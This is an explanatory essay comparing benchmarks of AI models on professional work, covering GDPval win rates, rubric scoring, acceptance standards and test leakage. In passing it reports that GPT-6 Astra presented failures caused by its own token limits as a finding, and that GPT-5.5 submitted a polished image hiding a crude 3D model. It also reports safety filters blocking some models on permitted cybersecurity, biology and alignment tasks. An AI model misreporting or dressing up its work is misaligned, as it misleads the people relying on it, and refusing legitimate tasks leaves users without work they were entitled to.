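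This is a reasonable way to track the most capable models if the revenue forecast is right. It is less useful to a property manager who wants to know whether AI can draft a lease, and the forecast could soon be out of date if capable models become cheap enough for ordinary work. Kan and colleagues also wanted tasks that leading models usually fail, so the best model's result of 12% at launch isn't an estimate of how much of the work in these fields AI can do.

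| | GDPval | JobBench | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects by | Share of GDP, then wages | Workers' wish to delegate, then wages | Expected AI revenue |
| Scope | 44 occupations | 35 occupations | 11 fields |
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 public | 130 | 206 |
| Difficulty | A colleague can complete it | Agents together meet over 90% of requirements | Leading models usually fail |

An employer deciding where to use AI might prefer to sample tasks from the firm's own recent work instead of using any of these three lists. This would also let the test include the proprietary software and private data that public tests have to exclude.

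### Keeping tasks out of training data

Once a task is public, developers may train on it, deliberately or by accident when they collect text from the web in bulk. OpenAI posted the requests and reference files for GDPval's 220 released tasks on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, and Li and colleagues posted JobBench there.

A model can learn the easily missed details of such tasks, even though it can't memorise a single correct letter as it could for a multiple-choice exam. The JobBench paper prints the full grading criteria for several tasks. In one, about an attack on an online shop, the AI has to notice that the shop's web server has no encrypted connection, even though valid certificates exist. A model trained on the paper might mention this without having examined the server files. JobBench's agents are also allowed to search the web during the test, so they could find the criteria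 without such training.

Training on similar tasks is harder to rule out. Snorkel AI, a data company, offers a dataset called GDPval+ that extends GDPval's approach to harder and more interactive tasks. Such training can teach a model real skills, but if the model improves mainly at self-contained requests with tidy files, its score will rise faster than its usefulness at work. Developers have a reason to care about that score, since Kan and colleagues note that major model releases still report GDPval results more than a year after its publication.

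Private tasks reduce the risk, but outsiders then can't check whether the tasks are fair. Anyone who tests a company's model through its online service has to send the company the tasks, so they need a promise that it won't train on them. Keeping tasks private also doesn't prevent their owner from training on them. OpenAI, for example, holds the 1,100 unreleased GDPval tasks and also trains models that are tested on GDPval.

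Keeping some tasks private lets the designer check whether gains on the public tasks carry over to unseen ones. Suppose a model from before the release scores 50% on both public and private tasks, and a later model scores 80% on the public ones and 65% on the private ones. The gain is 30 points on the public tasks but only 15 on the private ones, which suggests leakage or narrow practice. This check works only if the two sets are about equally hard. GDPval's seem close enough, with an average difficulty rating of 3.3 out of 5 for the released tasks and 3.2 for the full set. Writing new tasks for every round would avoid most leakage, but the designer would have to run older models on the new tasks to compare scores across years.

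## Grading by blind comparison with a professional's work

To turn graders' judgment into a score, GDPval shows a professional two deliverables for the same task, one by an AI and one by a human colleague. The professional picks the better one without being told which is which.

### What GDPval's graders do

Each grader works in the occupation the task comes from. The grader reads the request and its reference files, then ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by the professional who wrote the task. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the possible verdicts on an AI deliverable are "better", "as good as" and "worse than". Graders must also justify their rankings in writing.

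Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A model that wins three of its nine comparisons on a task scores 33%, whether it wrote one excellent memo that all three graders preferred and two poor ones that nobody did, or three middling memos that each won over one grader. Researchers should publish the results for each attempt as well as the average, so that readers can tell an erratic model from one whose work divides opinion.

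The main advantage of this method is that nobody has to agree in advance on what a good deliverable contains, so a grader can mark down a fault that the test's designers never thought of. The human deliverable helps the grader spot such faults because it shows what one competent professional chose to include. If a tax adviser's memo to Anna mentions the deadline and the AI's memo doesn't, even a grader who had forgotten the rule would notice the difference. Comparing two AI memos that both omit the deadline would not reveal the omission.

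### Counting ties

A win rate depends on what the test does with ties. These are invented results for two systems after nine comparisons each:

| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins only | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 | 0 | 5 | 44% | 44% |
| System B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 22% | 56% |

System A wins twice as often as system B, but B has the higher combined rate of wins and ties. The win rate is more useful to an employer who hopes that AI will improve on the present work, and the combined rate to one who only needs the work to be no worse.

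OpenAI's headline figure is the percentage of comparisons that the AI won or tied. AI draws level with professionals somewhere above 50% on this measure, because ties count as well as wins. If two equally good professionals competed and a fifth of the comparisons were ties, each would win 40% and so score 60%. Subtracting the AI's score from 100% gives the exact percentage of comparisons it lost.

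Even the GDPval paper is unclear about whether its win rate includes ties. Its cost analysis defines the win rate as how often graders rated the model's deliverable better than the human one, and gives 39.0% for GPT-5. But the news site CoinGeek reported at the time that GPT-5 won or drew 38.8% of tasks. Wins alone can't exceed wins and ties together, so the 39.0% almost certainly includes ties.

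### Results since September 2025

The best of the seven models in the first round was Claude Opus 4.1, with 47.6% wins or ties. Graders therefore preferred the human's work in 52.4% of comparisons, so the model lost more often than it won, however many ties there were. (The paper also describes the result as "just over half the tasks", which looks like a slip, since OpenAI's announcement has "just under half".)

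The table gives the main results that OpenAI has published on this measure.

| Model | Published | Wins or ties | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 38.8% | Professionals |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% | Professionals |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | Professionals |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | Not stated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% | Not stated |
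| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | Not stated |

The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that the model matched or exceeded professionals in 83.0% of comparisons, but doesn't state who judged them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it attributed that model's 70.9% to expert human judges, so the rise from 47.6% to 70.9% is based on experts' judgments. OpenAI also has an AI grader, which in September 2025 it considered too unreliable to replace experts. If OpenAI has switched to that grader since GPT-5.2, part of the further rise to 84.9% could come from the switch, so readers can't treat the whole table as one series of expert judgments.

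At 84.9%, the model lost only 15.1% of comparisons. Unless about 70% of all comparisons were ties, it won more often than it lost. That is a stronger result than the abstract of the paper's 2026 conference version suggests, where Patwardhan and colleagues still describe the best models as "approaching industry experts". (The same abstract now specifies that the tasks are knowledge work.)

Small differences between models' scores are weak evidence that one model is better. If OpenAI still used 220 tasks with nine comparisons each, the margin of error for GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% would be about 1.6 points either way if all the comparisons were independent, and about 4.7 points if the nine comparisons for each task always had the same result. GPT-5.5's lead of 1.9 points over GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance. The more expensive Pro versions of both models scored slightly lower than the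 ordinary ones, at 82.3% and 82.0%.

The scores also depend on settings and tools, so they describe a product as it was on the day of the test. OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at a higher reasoning effort than GPT-5.2. In the first round, the researchers ran Claude through its own user interface to use its new file-creation feature, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code.

In July 2026, the results table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed ratings from GDPval-AA v2 instead of a win rate against professionals. The testing company Artificial Analysis adapted GDPval-AA v2 from OpenAI's tasks. Claude Fable 5 has 1,760 points, GPT-5.6 Sol 1,748 and GPT-5.5 1,494. These are Elo ratings, which work much like Arena's scores. On the usual Elo scale, a 254-point lead means GPT-5.6 Sol should beat GPT-5.5 about 81% of the time. The ratings only compare models with one another, so they don't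 show whether any of the work is as good as a professional's. The table also doesn't show whether people or an AI did the grading.

On this version, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap is enough to lose about 56% of comparisons between the two, although GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on two other tests of office work. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, against 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so perhaps it did less work on finishing its files. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include no GDPval score of either kind.

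### Graders who recognise the AI

Removing names doesn't make a comparison blind if graders can still tell from the work who made it. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the file names but left the style and content unchanged. They acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person, and that Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files also had black squares at first. A grader who had seen a few of these files could probably have recognised the next one.

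Suppose a model would score 60% if graders couldn't tell which deliverable was the AI's. If graders recognise the AI's work in half of the comparisons, and turn a fifth of its wins and ties in that half into losses, the score falls to 54%. An equally good model that is harder to recognise would score higher and appear better. The bias could also raise scores, if some graders are impressed by AI. Experiments on fiction have produced conflicting results on whether an AI label changes people's ratings, so nobody can correct the scores by a standard amount.

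A test designer can measure how well the blinding works by asking a separate group of professionals, who do no grading, to guess which deliverable in each pair is the AI's. If they are right about half the time, the blinding works. Asking the graders is less informative, because a grader who expects AI to do poor work will guess that the worse deliverable is the AI's. Giving every deliverable the same fonts and removing sentences in which a model names itself would hide some clues. Rewriting the prose would hide more, but then the graders would no longer be judging the model's own work.

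### Why the AI lost, and how much layout mattered

Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' written reasons for preferring the human's work. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they hadn't fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to provide a promised file, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 followed instructions best and lost mainly because of formatting errors. GPT-5 and Grok made the fewest accuracy errors, though all four models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

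Each loss got only one label, even when a report was both badly laid out and wrong, so these counts don't show how common each fault was. A model that doesn't deliver a spreadsheet also can't lose for a mistake in it, which may partly explain Grok's good record on accuracy.

Experts notice layout too. Claude Opus 4.1 had a higher overall score than GPT-5 and excelled at aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 excelled at accuracy. GPT-5 did best on plain-text deliverables, and Claude did best on every other file type, including PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. That fits the idea that graders reward good presentation but doesn't prove it, because the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work.

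An experiment with GPT-5's instructions is better evidence. The researchers told the model to check its work thoroughly, to convert each page to an image and look at it, and to avoid unusual characters and unnecessary words. The share of runs in which it inspected its files as images rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. The model was the same, so its knowledge of accounting or nursing hadn't changed. Some of the gain may have come from corrections to the substance, since the researchers also asked for those.

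Graders can be right to reward layout. Nobody can show a client a slide with half the text cut off, and Patwardhan and colleagues consider it a strength of GDPval that experts judge structure, style and relevance as well as correctness. It is a problem, however, when a well-formatted document wins despite an error that the client would care about more. A win rate can't show how often that happens, but the graders' written reasons can help if the graders noticed the error.

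The average also depends on the mix of tasks. Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer, so the same models would have had a higher average on a test with more short tasks. The strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model did poorly.

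### One professional's work as the yardstick

Each GDPval task has one human deliverable, so the win rate measures how often the AI beats that piece of work. Even a professional with 14 years' experience sometimes makes mistakes. If the tax adviser's memo also left out Anna's deadline, the AI could win with a tidier table. A grader who knew the rule would see that both memos were inadequate, but could only rank them and criticize them in the written reasons. Arena's voters, by contrast, can mark both answers as bad.

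The standard may also be too strict. The person who produced the human deliverable also wrote the request, so they knew what it was supposed to mean. Another professional might have read it differently and lost the comparison for that reason. Having a second professional do the same tasks would show how much this matters. If graders rated the second professional's work as good as or better than the first's in 65% of comparisons, an AI that scored 65% would be about level with a typical colleague, and one that scored 50% would be clearly behind. Paying for a second deliverable on even 50 of the tasks would make the AI's score much easier to interpret.

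A high win rate also doesn't mean that most of the work is good by a fixed standard. In results OpenAI published in July 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 31.3% on a set of internal management consulting tasks and 46.9% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows. Those tests use different tasks and scoring from GDPval, so the results don't contradict GPT-5.5's 84.9% there. But a manager who read 84.9% as the share of assignments that GPT-5.5 can do properly would be badly misled.

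Patwardhan and colleagues give the lack of an upper limit as another advantage of comparing deliverables. An exam can't measure improvement once a model gets full marks, but a memo can always be better. This advantage lasts only if the work used for comparison is replaced with better work. No model can score above 100% against the same human deliverables, and at 84.9% there is already little room left. The researchers suggest replacing the human work with that of increasingly strong models. Ratings such as those from GDPval-AA do something similar, and they could keep rising for as long as graders can tell which of two deliverables is better. However, the score then no longer has an obvious connection to what a professional would produce.

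### What clinicians prefer and what they consider safe

A preference also doesn't show how bad a loss is. A care plan that loses because of a clumsy sentence and one that loses because of a dangerous dose each count as one loss. OpenAI later had other experts rate how serious GPT-5's losses were. A deliverable can also win despite a dangerous mistake if the other one was worse or just less readable.

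Medicine has the best data on this. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 blind comparisons from MOOVE, a website where clinicians judge AI answers to medical questions. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries took part. They chose the better of two models' answers, with no human answer in the comparison, and also scored answers on several criteria from −2 to +2. A score of −1 or −2 for harmlessness or accuracy means the answer could mislead or endanger someone.

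Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety. For about 5,160 comparisons, they could check clinicians' choices against their own scores. The table below is derived from the study's figures.

| The preferred answer's score was | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the other's | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

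These results support the use of preferences more than the paper's conclusion suggests. When a clinician scored one answer as less harmful than the other, they preferred it 93% of the time. When they scored one as more accurate, they preferred it 97% of the time. Some of this agreement may be artificial, since people who have already chosen a favourite tend to score it well on everything.

The more serious problem is that both answers got the same score for harmlessness in 42% of comparisons, so the choice had to rest on something else. That is reasonable if both answers were safe, but if both were dangerous, a dangerous answer still won. Clinicians gave a failing score for accuracy to 86.9% of answers about electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity), so the winner in most of those comparisons was probably wrong too. In endocrinology, only 0.3% of answers failed. A single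 ranking of models would not show this difference.

A model can rank first in doctors' preferences and still get many failing scores for harmlessness. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B was the most preferred of the 12 models in the paper's main table, but it also had the highest failure rate, at 18.0% of ratings. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was second to last in preference and failed in 6.8%. Across all 12 models, preference rank and failure rate were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.06. (A chart in the paper gives −0.64, which doesn't match the table.) The models didn't all get the same questions, and only some had to interpret images, so a model could have a high failure rate because its cases were harder. The failure rates therefore don't show that GPT-OSS is more dangerous than Llama.

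Elhassan and colleagues also argue that superficial features influenced the clinicians slightly more than safety did, but their analysis can't settle whether good presentation misled the clinicians. They tried to predict the choices from different sets of features and measured the fit on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing. Accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551, and the "surface" features of length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588. Completeness isn't superficial, though, because an answer that leaves out a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe, just as the reply to Anna was incomplete without the deadline. The two sets also overlap a great deal, since all the features together scored only 0.731.

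*MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building medical language models, reports a similar result with AI graders. They preferred five of six specially trained models to the originals, in one case in 89.7% of comparisons. When one of the graders judged each of MOOVE's criteria separately, the largest gains were in clarity and completeness, and the most common verdict on safety was a tie. The 89.7% is therefore not evidence of a gain in safety.

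As a remedy, Elhassan and colleagues reverse a clinician's vote whenever the clinician gave the rejected answer a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy, and then recalculate the ranking. This corrects the few contradictory votes but leaves ties unchanged, so an unsafe answer can still win against another unsafe answer. They also recommend publishing failure rates for each specialty alongside any ranking, which is more useful. This would also work for GDPval, because a grader who has already spent an hour comparing two deliverables would need only a few more minutes to record whether each one was fit to use.

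## Grading by rubric or acceptance standard

A blind comparison shows which of two deliverables is better, but the better one may still be unfit to use. With a rubric or an acceptance standard, graders judge each deliverable on its own. A grader with a rubric checks the work against a list of criteria, and the test's designer turns the results into a score. A grader with an acceptance standard answers one question, such as whether a client or employer would accept the work as is. Graders can reach opposite verdicts on the same memo depending on which method they use, and the verdict under a rubric can also reverse depending on how the rubric is scored.

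### Writing the list and adding up the points

The best-known rubric test is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed to it. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with criteria on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and communication. Each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Negative criteria describe faults, such as telling someone with chest pain to wait until morning, and a reply loses points for each fault it contains. An AI grader decides which criteria a reply meets.

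*TheraAgent* (2026), a paper on treatment planning, gives the score as the points a reply earned divided by the most it could have earned. A reply earns the most when it meets every positive criterion and commits none of the faults, so the formula is:

score = (positive points earned − penalty points) / (all positive points available)

Penalties lower the top of this fraction and leave the bottom unchanged. A reply with more penalties than points gets a score below 0.

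OpenAI also made smaller versions of HealthBench. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) describes HealthBench Consensus, which keeps 34 important criteria that passed repeated validation, and HealthBench Hard, a set of cases on which leading models scored only 32%. The successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases in which clinicians ask the questions. Its score is adjusted for length because, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes, length can influence automated grading. A long reply mentions more things, so it has more chances to meet a criterion.

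An expert can write a rubric by starting from a finished answer. The clinicians in the controlled comparison wrote a model answer, then broke it into separate weighted criteria. Each criterion should describe one thing that a grader can mark as present or absent. For example, "states that the sale must close by the end of August 2027" is a better criterion than "discusses the residence rule well," which two graders would argue over. For JobBench, Li and colleagues also required that a grader be able to judge each criterion without looking at the others.

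The expert then weights the criteria. In *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), investment bankers gave each criterion 1 point if it was nice to have, 3 if minor, 5 if major and 10 if critical. Such weights are opinions, including the choice to make a critical criterion worth two major ones, so a designer should check whether the ranking of models changes under other reasonable weights.

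Finally, someone should test the rubric on a professional's work. In *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents in banking, consulting and law, experts graded their own reference answers against the rubrics they had written. Other experts then did 96 of the 480 tasks from scratch. They found a minor problem with the request, the rubric or the accompanying data in 10% of those tasks, although the tasks had already been through several rounds of review.

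The length of rubrics varies enormously. APEX-Agents has about 4 criteria per task, JobBench about 36 and BankerToolBench about 150.

### Two tax memos under three rules

Suppose a tax firm asks two AI agents each to write a memo on when Anna should sell her condo. Memo A is thorough except that it omits the deadline, while Memo B includes the deadline but is rather bare. The invented rubric below uses the bankers' weights and adds one negative criterion.

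| Criterion | Points | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that she meets the residence rule on both dates | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Counts the months of residence correctly | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the end of August 2027 as the deadline | 10 | No | Yes |
| Asks about the gain on any earlier home | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Estimates the tax at stake | 5 | Yes | No |
| Lists the records she should keep | 5 | Yes | No |
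| Names the tax return for each sale date | 3 | Yes | No |
| Fits on one page | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Compares the dates in a table | 1 | Yes | No |
| Promises that she will owe no tax | −10 | No | No |

The positive criteria add up to 50 points. Memo A earns 40 and memo B earns 36. If memo A had also promised Anna that she would owe no tax, it would have lost 10 points and scored 30/50, or 60%.

| Rule | Memo A | Memo B |
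|---|---|---|
| Weighted partial credit | 80% | 72% |
| Every 10-point criterion required | Fail | Pass |
| A senior adviser would send it as it is | No | Yes |

Memo A has the higher score, but it is the one that could cost Anna up to $37,500. With partial credit, points for a list of records, a table and an estimate can make up for a missing deadline, but Anna can't use those items to recover a lost exclusion.

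The last row depends on whose acceptance the grader is considering. Anna, the client, would accept memo A, but a senior adviser at the firm would send it back. An acceptance standard therefore has to specify whose acceptance counts, and if that person can't see the flaw, a professional has to judge the work on their behalf.

Some test designers combine the rules by giving a score of zero for a serious fault and partial credit otherwise. Under that rule, memo A would score 0% and memo B 72%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes such a rule for AutomationBench, in which agents carry out office tasks in simulated business software. An agent scores zero for a task if it does something forbidden, and otherwise its score is the share of the goals it reached. This rule keeps most of the detail of partial credit, but wrongly finding a serious fault reduces the score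 for the whole task to zero. In the company's version of Harvey LAB, a legal test, each of three graders passes a deliverable only if it meets every criterion, and the task scores zero if the AI made up anything material.

### Bankers' scores and bankers' verdicts

*BankerToolBench* is the clearest real case because Lau and colleagues applied several grading rules to the same models' work. Most of the researchers work for the data company Handshake AI. They built 100 tasks with the help of 502 current and former investment bankers. The tasks are the kind that junior bankers do, such as a valuation in Excel or a set of slides for a client, and each took bankers five hours on average. An AI grader checked the models' files against rubrics. Bankers separately rated some of the work without the rubrics, scoring how close it was to something they would send to their boss, from 1 (unusable) to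 5 (sendable as it is).

These are the results for GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Weighted share of criteria met | Just over half |
| Score high enough to match a banker's rating of 4 or 5 | 16% of tasks |
| The same, on all three attempts | 13% of tasks |
| Every critical criterion met | 2% of tasks |
| Rated sendable as it is | 0% of the work that bankers rated |

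A headline could truthfully report any of these figures. The 16% is easy to misread, since a rating of 4 means the work needs light edits. Lau and colleagues found the score that best separated work rated 4 or 5 from the rest, and counted every deliverable above it as acceptable. Only 2% of the deliverables met every critical criterion, so most of the acceptable ones must have missed at least one. Bankers had confirmed that missing even one would make the work unfit to show a client. A senior banker might still be glad to get such a draft if the fault was quick to find and fix.

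Lau and colleagues warn that even work with a score above 95 can be unfit for a client. The length of the rubrics helps explain this. If a rubric has 150 criteria worth an average of 5 points each, a critical criterion worth 10 points is only 1.3% of the 750-point total. A deliverable could miss three such criteria and still score 96%. Adding more minor criteria makes a rubric more thorough, but it also reduces the share of the score lost to a fatal flaw, unless the designer uses a separate rule for critical items.

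### Epoch AI's attempt to hand over its own work

The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. In February 2026, one of its researchers had tried to hand over his job to AI, which failed every task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that by October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the rubric items Epoch would use to judge an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. Hong and colleagues also report that the work on every task would still have been rejected or revised if an employee had submitted it.

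One example shows why the remaining 35% matters. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. That conclusion would have been wrong even if the rest of the experiment had been sound.

Hong and colleagues caution that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the items the models met may have been the easier ones. The models tended to do better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment.

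The average also excludes a simple chart-making task, which Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step. If the remaining five categories count equally and charts had stayed in as a sixth with a perfect score, the leaders' average would have been about 71%. Removing solved tasks keeps a test useful for finding out what AI still can't do. But it also makes the score a poor measure of how much of Epoch's work AI has taken over, because the score could stay at 65% while that amount grew.

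### Freelance projects and real clients

The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses an acceptance standard instead of a rubric. Its 240 projects are jobs that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields including architecture, 3D design, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's deliverable is at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

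When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. Scale AI found that 45.6% of the failed submissions were below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, and some were both. The freelancers had earned $143,991 for all the projects, and the ones Manus passed were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of that. Weighting projects by price would have roughly halved its score, because it mostly succeeded on the cheaper ones.

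The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer results, from July 2026: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. These correspond to 15, 20 and 38 of 240 projects. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1% for Fable 5, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of projects. The five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be due to chance, but Fable 5's lead is too large for that.

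Some of the rise since 2025 comes from better test conditions. The newer models could operate graphical programs, had up to 24 hours per project, and worked with a second AI that criticised each draft the way a demanding client would. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more. These conditions fairly test what current products can do, but they make the sixfold increase an unreliable measure of how much the models themselves improved.

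The Center for AI Safety describes the standard as work that a paying client would accept. Matching a professional's deliverable is a stricter test, since a client might accept a somewhat worse logo for a tenth of the price. The evaluators also have to open the files, because someone who looked only at a picture of the work might accept a poor submission. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

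GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval but 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare its work with a professional's and count a tie as a success, so the grading rules are too similar to explain much of the gap. Most of it must come from differences in the tasks, since GDPval mainly involves documents, spreadsheets and slides, while much of the Remote Labor Index involves 3D models, video and sound.

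The freelance marketplace Upwork built *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) from 322 jobs in its records for which a client had paid a fixed price on completion. Successful Upwork freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and labelled each one critical, important, optional or a pitfall. A deliverable must meet every critical criterion to be acceptable, and pitfalls are faults to avoid, such as factual errors. Freelancers also grade the work, marking each criterion as passed or failed and explaining why, so a developer can see which part of a job went wrong.

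The payments prove that somebody wanted the work, which most tests can't show, but not that the criteria match what the client cared about. To protect privacy, Yi and colleagues didn't let the freelancers see the original deliverable or the messages between client and freelancer, so the freelancers had to infer the client's wishes from the job post. The clients never judged the AI's work. The jobs are also simple and well defined by design, so a high score on them wouldn't carry over to projects like those in the Remote Labor Index.

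### A nine-point scale for everyday tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, applied an acceptance standard to far more kinds of work. The MIT team used GPT-4 to select duties from O*NET for which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and the final set has 6,648 duties. Workers with experience of a duty rated AI responses from 1 to 9 by how a hypothetical manager would see them. A rating of 1 to 3 means the response isn't useful, 4 to 6 means it is useful after editing, and 7 or above means the manager could use it without edits.

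| Rating | Meaning | Share of responses with at least this rating |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Just sufficient | 60.0% |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

Subtracting the rows shows that 10.3% of responses got exactly 7, 22.7% got 8 and 27.0% got 9. Raising the pass mark from 7 to 8 lowers the pass rate by about ten percentage points, and raising it from 7 to 9 lowers it by 33. These shares are averages over 41 models, many of them now old. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the leading models' share of usable responses rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

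Workers found 60% of responses usable without edits, while bankers found none of the AI's work ready to send. The difference in tasks helps explain the gap. The bankers judged sets of linked files that take hours to build, which leave more room for error than the texts of at most 700 words that the workers judged. Those texts were also written from requests that already contained all the relevant information. The workers gave each response a single overall rating without a professional's answer beside it, which makes omissions easy to miss. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out work that depends on editing files or going back and forth with other people, so their 60% is best read as a figure for short written answers.

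### Code that a maintainer would merge

In software, acceptance is often a recorded decision. The maintainer of an open-source project reviews each proposed change and either merges it into the code or rejects it. Automated tests can show that a change works, but a maintainer might still reject it because it is hard to read or breaks something the tests don't cover.

The coding company Cognition designed FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, to grade code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. In Artificial Analysis' version, models attempt each of 132 tasks three times. Automated tests and an AI grader with a rubric check the result, and a change that fails any blocking check scores zero. In its November 2026 launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported that the model scored 49.1%, the highest among the models it compared.

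That figure may not be the share of changes that maintainers would merge. If changes that pass the blocking checks can still earn partial credit, a score of about 49% could mean that 60% of all the changes passed, with an average score of 82%, and the rest scored zero. The checks are also only a prediction of what a maintainer would decide. A developer could test it by submitting a sample of the changes to willing maintainers and counting how many they merged.

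### Why one model scores 73.5% and 12.0%

In autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored anywhere from 9% to 74% on tests of professional work.

| Test | What counts as success | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Every criterion met (rule in version 1.0) | 73.5% |
| Agents' Last Exam, score | Partial credit | 71.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam, pass rate | Whole task passed | 43.4% |
| GDPx | Pass or fail in finance and law | 12.0% |
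| Surge AI's tax test | At least 95% of criteria met | 9.2% |

The two rows for Agents' Last Exam come from the same attempts at the same 122 tasks, so the 28-point gap between them is due to the scoring rule alone. The rule can also change how models rank. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Opus 5.5 passed one more task than GPT-6 Astra but scored 71.6% to GPT-6 Astra's 73.1%.

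A lenient rule doesn't explain the high score on APEX-Agents, though. Vidgen and colleagues included only criteria that a deliverable must meet, and an agent that misses one fails the task. Tasks with fewer criteria are easier to pass under this rule. If an agent met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 3 criteria on 73% of attempts and all 30 on only 4%.

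Older models' results on banking tasks fit this explanation. GPT-5.2 met every criterion on 27.3% of the banking tasks in APEX-Agents, but met every critical criterion on only 1% of the tasks in BankerToolBench. The APEX-Agents banking tasks take about 1.4 hours and have 3 criteria on average, and only 17% require a file. Many end in a single number, such as a company's price-to-earnings ratio. BankerToolBench requires finished spreadsheets and slides, so its tasks involve more work and more possible failures. These results can't separate the two effects.

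The number of attempts can also change a score a great deal if the designer counts the best one or requires all of them to succeed. GPT-5.2 attempted each APEX-Agents task eight times:

| What counts | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Average share of criteria met | 38.7% |
| At least one of eight attempts passes | 40.0% |
| Average attempt passes | 23.0% |
| All eight attempts pass | 11.0% |

An employer who can recognise a good deliverable and throw away the rest might care about the 40.0%, but one who has to rely on each deliverable without checking it should look at the 11.0%. The APEX-Agents leaderboard reports an average over attempts. Running more attempts makes that average more precise but doesn't tend to raise it, so the number of attempts probably doesn't explain the 73.5%.

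Pass-or-fail grading and safety filters partly explain the low score on GDPx, but even together they can't account for most of the difference. Kan and colleagues report that nearly every model scored exactly 0 on the finance and law tasks, which a model either passes or fails. Safety filters also stopped some models, including Opus 5.5, from doing some of the tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, which lowered their overall scores. If the overall score is a plain average of the 11 fields, leaving out zeros in finance and law would raise Opus 5.5 from 12.0% to 14.7%. In the worst case, if it also scored 0 in the three filtered fields, the other six would average 22%.

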